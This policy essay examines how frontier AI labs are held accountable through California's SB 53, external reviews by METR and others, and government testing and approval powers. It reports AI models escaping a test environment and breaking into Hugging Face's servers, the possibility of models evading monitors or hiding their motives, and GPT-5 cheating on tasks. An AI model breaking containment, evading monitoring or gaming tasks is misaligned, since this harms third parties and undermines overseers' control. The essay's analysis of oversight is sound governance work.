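For cyberattack, the missing tier makes little practical difference. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 uses almost the same words, so any reader can work out the tier. The second tier for biological weapons also matches the older High threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI should have printed the tiers anyway, since the law exists partly to save readers from having to work them out, but it did tell the public roughly what they would have shown.

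Manipulation is a weak basis for a complaint under SB 53. OpenAI had not defined any tiers for manipulation, so it could not have assigned one. The manipulation category comes from the European Code, and influence operations and election interference are not among the catastrophic risks in California law.

On loss of control, the Midas Project has a much stronger case. OpenAI writes, without adding "where practicable", that "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Calling the tiers exploratory could excuse OpenAI for changing them or for not assigning one, but not for failing to make the estimate. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a summary of each catastrophic risk assessment they conduct under their frameworks, and the risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI should therefore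 have published a summary if it made the estimate, and it seems to have departed from its framework if it made none.

OpenAI could answer that it published relevant evidence under other headings. For example, it reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, which OpenAI treats as one route to loss of control. Neither covers the whole category. A model reaches the second tier if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can also reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's view on whether Astra could do this was worth publishing because its models had escaped from a test in July.

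The reply about the Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI states in the newer document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of Californian law. OpenAI can regard the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the FGF, but the FGF is the text it told California it would follow.

None of this proves a violation, because OpenAI may have estimated the risk and recorded it in a report that European regulators have and the public does not. Still, outsiders identified the possible violation using only the statute, the framework and the system cards, which they could not have done if OpenAI had published nothing.

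### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers, which is close to what many people would imagine a "critical safety incident" to be. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under the statute's definition, theft of a model's weights, unauthorized access to them, or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has described comes near that.

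The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count, but this exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their honesty. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than just finding a way past its barriers, which is unclear from what OpenAI has published. It would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could argue this, since the company itself said the attack showed that "theoretical" capabilities worked in the real world.

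Legislators chose to narrow the law by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the committee's analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The state probably lost little information through the omission this time. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, a report would have been due on 4 August, but OpenAI went public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked, though, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. If a model broke into a company that never noticed, the lab could be the only one to know, and under this definition it could lawfully withhold the incident from the state as long as nobody was hurt.

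### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have obtained a fine under SB 53 by early December 2026, but his office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the investigation concerns incidents resulting from the operation of OpenAI and its models, and that the office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena seeks more details about the models' security and the risks they pose.

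Bonta also has a way to put pressure on OpenAI that he does not have with other labs. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, reports that he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement requires security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

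Bonta's later lawsuit against OpenAI relies on much older laws not written for AI. Alabama did not need a frontier AI law to ask similar questions either. Its attorney general served OpenAI with a 17-page subpoena that cites only one section of the state's consumer-protection law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Two of the subpoena's sixteen requests cover every other time an OpenAI model used credentials it found on a public service or broke into a computer. Those requests go well beyond what SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report.

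General consumer law has therefore given investigators broader powers over the Hugging Face attack than the law written for frontier AI. But it mostly applies after something has gone wrong or a company has misled people. SB 53 could do more in a case like the missing assessment, where no one has suffered harm and the question is whether the lab followed its own framework. The Attorney General could settle that question fairly easily by asking OpenAI for the assessment. If he never does, other labs may conclude that they can ignore the less convenient parts of their frameworks.

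### How much publication has changed

In California, the largest labs can no longer legally keep their whole approach to catastrophic risk secret. The Future of Life Institute observed that Meta and xAI updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect on companies that were doing less than the leaders. It is harder to tell what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published because of the laws and what they would have published anyway.

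OpenAI wrote down more than it had before. Its Preparedness Framework has no general category for loss of control, while the newer document describes what a model at each level could do. The European Code, which requires companies to assess loss of control as a risk, probably contributed more to this change than SB 53 did. The new tiers are provisional, but the Midas Project could ask about them.

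SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a model only when it gives outsiders access to that model. The law therefore required no public report on the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though a lab may understand such models least. OpenAI's framework had to describe its general approach to internal use, but any assessment of that model would have gone to the state in a confidential summary.

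Even for released models, a complete report might not show how well the lab tested for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI had printed "Loss of control: Tier 1" in Astra's system card, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about, but readers would still have needed to know how OpenAI tested whether the model could evade monitoring, and whether the model had detected that it was being tested. The law requires only summaries, and a lab can write an accurate summary of a poor test.

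California's government has concluded that this is not enough. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. It would also widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how much of it to pursue.

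## Review by independent experts

Newsom's proposals would make independent testing compulsory, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Until rules like these take effect, outside experts mostly see what a lab agrees to show them. Labs are agreeing to more than they used to. On 3 December 2026, the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). How much these audits help will depend partly on what each lab asks its auditor to find out.

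### Four questions for a reviewer

An adequacy review assesses whether a lab's framework would keep the risk low if the lab followed it. A capability review determines whether a particular model has reached a threshold. A risk-report review examines a lab's written argument that its models are safe enough, and a compliance review checks whether the lab did what it promised. These reviews require very different access, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows.

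| Review | Access it needs | What it could have asked about the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | The published framework | Do OpenAI's rules cover models that it uses only in tests? |
| Capability | The model, ideally without its safeguards | Can the research model break into a defended company? |
| Risk report | The unredacted report and the evidence behind it | Did OpenAI have good reason to think the test environment would hold? |
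| Compliance | Internal records and private interviews with staff | Did staff follow OpenAI's own procedures on 27 June, when they let the test continue? |

Anyone can attempt an adequacy review. SaferAI, for example, graded twelve frameworks. Outsiders can also attempt a limited capability review from published results, as MCNAIR did for Anthropic's finding on biological weapons. Compliance is the hardest to judge from outside. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about whether OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale, and only the company's records could show that.

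The lab imagined earlier, with its vague commitments, would easily pass a compliance review because almost anything it did would count as "appropriate", but it should fail an adequacy review.

### METR's review of Anthropic in 2025

One of the most detailed published reviews concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties its policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

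Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August, and METR assessed the version it received on 26 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, and that Anthropic knew of no reason why the reasoning the model writes while working through a problem would look misleadingly innocent.

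The checklist led to the most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out its bad intentions without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published text, and Anthropic itself had apparently not known.

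METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted Anthropic's conclusions on all nine routes to sabotage that the report considered, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It mostly, but not fully, agreed with two of the three general arguments: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model could in theory be misaligned "instinctually", without writing its motives down, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR was not more worried partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

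The report improved during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor, some of them new.

METR also judged whether Anthropic's redactions hid anything important. It found them small and justified. They covered matters such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ. Only two mattered to METR's assessment, and Anthropic added a description of their contents. Readers of a redacted report normally have to trust the lab about what was removed, so having an outsider read both versions is valuable even if they find nothing wrong.

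METR could verify much less of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong and would have said so, an interview with one employee chosen at random would have a 10% chance of exposing the error. METR would need 22 such interviews for a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²). METR accepted many other claims in good faith and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

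### Later reviews at Anthropic and other labs

In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), its staff saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR published separate reviews of the February draft and the version it received in March.

METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic document, one of the regular risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its rewritten policy. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but METR found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed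 up research considerably before fully automating it, which the report's overall argument did not account for.

Even so, METR agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A lab can reach the right conclusion through a poor argument, so readers need a reviewer to judge both. But some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the model's release. METR's criticism implies that a reviewer who had only the report to go on should not have approved the release.

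METR published two versions of this review as well, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original. This is sensible because if a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected text, the lab benefits from the reviewer's corrections and the public never learns how weak the first draft was.

Other labs have also given METR access. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning and found many cases where the model cheated on tasks. OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

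Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted further information important to its conclusions. A shared assessment like this improves on reviewing each lab's own report because the reviewer chooses the question and applies it to all four companies over the same period. It also covers internal use, on which SB 53 requires no public report.

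OpenAI's Astra had much less visible outside scrutiny before release. OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient without reporting any results from the AI safety organisations it had promised to involve. The analysis it requested of the Hugging Face incident did not cover the decision of 27 June. Whoever sets the scope of a review can leave out the most embarrassing question, even if they have no influence over what the reviewers conclude.

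### Compliance reviews and levels of audit

METR's reviews of Anthropic mainly judged the company's arguments about risk, not whether it had kept its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders also check whether companies follow their own frameworks. It distinguishes these reviews from compliance audits, which usually concern legal obligations. That distinction is now less clear in California, where SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

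Homewood and colleagues set out the choices a company has to make about an independent review: who conducts it and when, what information reviewers may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, and how their findings affect development and release. For each choice, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. They expect reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to reassure outsiders. They also expect costs, leaks of sensitive information and damage to companies' reputations, though other industries' practices could reduce these problems. Fear of damage to its reputation is one of the few reasons a lab has to comply, so such damage isn't obviously a drawback for the public.

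*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, covers a wider range of safety and security claims and grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

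METR says its 2025 review, which was a pilot, would not have withstood deliberate deception, so it falls well short of the top level. A lab can call itself "independently reviewed" after a week of tests or after a year of inspections. If the level of the review were published, customers and legislators could tell which it was.

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for deeper access, with outside evaluators working inside the lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that these assessments should start with how labs monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern.

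Independent review could have helped at OpenAI in the summer. OpenAI's managers did not connect the agents' messages in May with the crash in July. An evaluator who could see both teams' records might have done so, but only if they had been looking at those tests.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and acts

Deeper access makes independence harder, because an evaluator who works inside a lab for months depends on it for information and perhaps for income. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses this directly. Its conditions include:

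- no ownership by a frontier AI company, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings
- several evaluators at each company, who can say where they disagree
- public findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions
- protection from retaliation, including the loss of funding
- access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work

The letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its own embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as the evaluator. Faculty's staff will test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators in this position can also check whether it is keeping its safety commitments, so the arrangement could include compliance review. Each company expects to invest at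 least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and is paying it. Anthropic openly acknowledges the problem and says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to bring Claude to large businesses and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt the product it is evaluating. Its evaluators may still be honest and skilful, but the arrangement appears to fail the letter's condition on other significant business. METR is more independent in this respect because it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models.

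Control over publication has worked better in practice than these arrangements might suggest. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. Both understood that Anthropic was checking for confidential information, not vetting the conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. But this understanding was informal, and a reviewer who expected a dispute would want it in the contract. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

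The least developed part of independent review is what happens after an unfavourable finding. METR's criticism in May prompted corrections to a report, but the model was already on sale and METR had no power over it. Under the White House accord of 29 September, which the six companies signed, an internal team at each company deals with the risks an assessor finds, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings and the response. The reviewer therefore has someone to report to, but the company still decides how to respond, which leaves publication of the findings as the main sanction.

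### What happened to auditors elsewhere

Companies in other industries have chosen and paid their own auditors for much longer than AI labs have. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing more than its audit fee if it upset Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts.

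Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors. Yet the board's staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately select riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion does not mean the company's accounts were false. But these auditors had agreed-upon accounting rules, professional exams and decades of practice, none of which AI evaluators have.

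The best evidence on reforming audits comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

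For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Each has an equivalent for AI, but some would be hard to introduce.

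| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI labs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors to plants | Somebody other than the lab picks the reviewer | Very few reviewers have the skills, and some will have conflicts |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | All labs pay into a fund | Somebody independent has to run it |
| Repeat measurements at some plants | Another team repeats part of the review | The lab has to give both teams access |
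| Bonuses for accuracy in the second year | Higher pay for findings that prove correct | The truth may take years to emerge, if it ever does |

The last two depend on there being something close to a correct answer. Two people can measure the same chimney, or count how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, and compare results, but they may never settle whether the model hides its motives. Repeat checks would therefore work best for capability reviews and for factual parts of a compliance review, such as whether a monitoring tool was switched on.

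Central funding looks like the easiest reform to copy. There are only a handful of leading labs, their safety budgets are large, and one of them has said it would prefer a pooled system. Central funding would also let a reviewer give a lab a bad verdict without losing the next contract. METR can risk that loss because donors support it, but most commercial firms can't.

### Who counts as a qualified reviewer?

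The White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. The complaint is still right, because the published commitments set a date for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit.

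Desai also points out that the necessary skills are split between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and professional auditors, who know how to test internal controls and evidence. A review of biological risk would also need biologists. Few organisations have all of these skills, and training more people will take longer than the four weeks the labs gave themselves to hire someone.

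The shortage of agreed methods is at least as serious. METR had to design its own checklist and scale for judging Anthropic's arguments, and another competent reviewer might have asked for different evidence and called a "minor" issue "significant". The Evaluator Forum has written AEF-1, a standard for the terms of an evaluation, and METR is among its early adopters. For ordinary business uses of AI, the American accountants' professional body has paired an established kind of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Neither effort resolves the disagreements over what counts as "significant" help with a weapon.

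### The labs' plan for a standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to fill some of this gap themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. They hope to launch it by early 2027 and have provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

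There is a good case for it, since the three companies have much of the necessary expertise and common tests would make their findings easier to compare than today's separate frameworks do. Certification would set some minimum qualifications for the White House's promised auditors. The companies could also begin sooner than Congress. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation, though one with open questions.

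The obvious objection is that labs would write the tests and approve the examiners, so an auditor that had failed a member's model might worry about keeping its certificate. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. Competitors also have reason to resist, since a body run by three companies could set standards that suit those three. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), although Meta later signed the accord.

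The labs modeled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions. The labs' version would have no government oversight, and it is unclear from reports of the plan what it could do to a member that broke the rules. If a lab could resign after a ruling against it, the body would have less power over it than FINRA has over a small brokerage firm.

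A standards body could do more than any single lab to solve the problem of labs paying their own reviewers. It could collect fees from every member, assign certified reviewers to labs, send a second team to repeat some of the work, and publish the results. Labs would then no longer choose or directly pay the people who judge them. People from outside the labs would need to control the body's board and budget. Otherwise, the labs would still be choosing and paying their reviewers through an intermediary.

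## What governments and regulators can see

If the law allows it, a government can make a lab hand over its records or take a model off the market. A reviewer hired by the lab can publish an unfavorable verdict but has neither of these powers. So far, most officials who oversee frontier AI rely on reports that labs write and tests that labs agree to. The table lists the main forms of access from weakest to strongest.

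| Form of access | What the authority learns | What it can do next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | What the lab has concluded, usually in summary | Ask questions, which the lab may not have to answer | California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary testing | How a model that the lab submits performs on the authority's tests | Warn the lab, and perhaps the public | The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
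| Power to demand documents and models | Whatever it thinks to ask for | Impose fines, require safeguards or have a model withdrawn | The EU's AI Office |
| Resident examiners | What staff see and decide, as it happens | Object at once, or alert someone who can stop the work | SAFE AI Act (proposed) |
| Approval before release | Whatever the lab must show to get permission | Refuse | MONITOR Act (proposed) |

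A regulator with more power does not always have more information. An authority that approves models could see only a short application, while an examiner inside a lab could know almost everything and be unable to act on it.

### Confidential reports

Under SB 53, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The public does not see the assessments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

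The office can do little with these summaries. The law gives it no express power to demand the full assessment, test the model or order a change. If a lab wrote that it had reviewed its hacking tests and judged the risk of an escape low, the office could ask for the evidence, but the lab could decline.

From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor an annual report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined information. So few companies train models this large that the figures may be too vague to be useful or easy to trace to one lab. The law does not require the report to cover the internal-use summaries.

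Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump's AI task force told labs in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that sets a deadline for these reports or a penalty for missing it.

### Voluntary testing

Officials can get evidence that doesn't come from the lab by testing its models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview and published the results, which gave outsiders some of their best independent evidence about the model. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Axios reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements to let the government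 test their models (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a new executive order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several departments, working partly through the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

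The administration finished the accompanying framework by early August but did not publish it, so the public knows about it mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release, during which the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These limits could usefully restrain internal use, but only for a month.

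Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for checking a product, since an early version may behave differently. But by then a lab may have used the model internally for months, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not a product.

### The European Union's power to demand

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and other information from a company. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the interface that software developers use or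 by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses or gives misleading information can be fined.

Of the authorities described so far, the AI Office comes closest to a forum in Bovens's full sense, because it can question a lab, judge the answers and impose consequences under a published law. The EU's courts can review its decisions.

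Its main weakness is that officials have to know what to ask for. Even the OpenAI managers who handled the crash in July had not heard about the agents' messages, and an official in Brussels would have had less reason to ask for them. The Act also mostly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that attacks another company might lose that exemption, but only after the attack.

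### Resident examiners and approval in Congress

Someone who works inside a lab can notice a problem without knowing in advance which document to request. American bank supervisors and nuclear regulators have long stationed examiners at the companies they oversee. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside each AI lab to test models before internal or external deployment. Had it been in force, evaluators could have examined OpenAI's research model before anyone used it.

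*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this draft with two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

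The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the regulator is overworked. Under FRONTIER, a lab may release a model unless the regulator stops it, so a slow regulator lets dangerous models through, and a careless lab might prefer a weak one. Under MONITOR, the lab has to wait for permission. A slow regulator would then hold up safe models too, which would give labs a reason to want it well staffed.

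SAFE AI would go furthest. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting work would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft when it appeared, those measures would have started around the middle of 2028.

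None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least for now. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then.

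### Approval without a statute

The executive order of 2 June states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release, and it told the government which partners were taking part. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

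The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the inference is reasonable, because a company that has just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will not treat a request as optional. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes sources who say that officials now decide which companies get early access, and a White House official who denies that the administration approves private companies' releases.

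If the reports are right, the US government can already block American labs from releasing a model. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares its review to "a secret regulatory regime". The labs are accountable to the government in practice, because it can question them and make them change their plans. But the public cannot tell which models it stopped, what those models could do, or whether it treated similar models alike.

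### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each faced a danger that was too sensitive to describe in full. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, says that each company had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography securing the internet is weaker than people had believed. The weakness is in the mathematics, so companies cannot remove it by fixing a mistake in their software.

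The labs said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

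None of the cyberattack thresholds compared earlier mentions this capability. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that find and exploit flaws in many well-defended systems. A weakness in a common form of encryption could expose more systems than any ordinary software flaw, but it is not yet a working attack. VandeHei reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, which could be tiny while the findings stay secret but enormous if they leak. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattack.

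This discovery did not take the labs by surprise. According to the joint statement, they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with Mythos Preview. Although a framework cannot list every discovery in advance, the labs were watching for this capability and could have named it, with a threshold and a planned response, without helping any attacker. General wording about cyberattack might be stretched to cover it, but the joint statement cites neither a framework nor a threshold, so outsiders cannot compare what the labs did with anything they had promised.

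### Who could judge the labs' response?

The US government knows the most. The NSA is also well qualified, as it employs many of the world's leading codebreakers. It could apply the administration's classified threshold or judge whether the labs had protected the findings well enough. However, the agency both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it might sometimes prefer that a weakness remain unfixed. On 2 December it publicly urged an immediate move to the newer standards, which suggests that it did not prefer that this time.

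California may not be entitled to any information about the findings. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which does not describe researchers studying a cipher with a model's help. The labs could therefore argue that the findings did not belong in their confidential summaries. The findings also do not appear to count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and no model is known to have deceived its developer.

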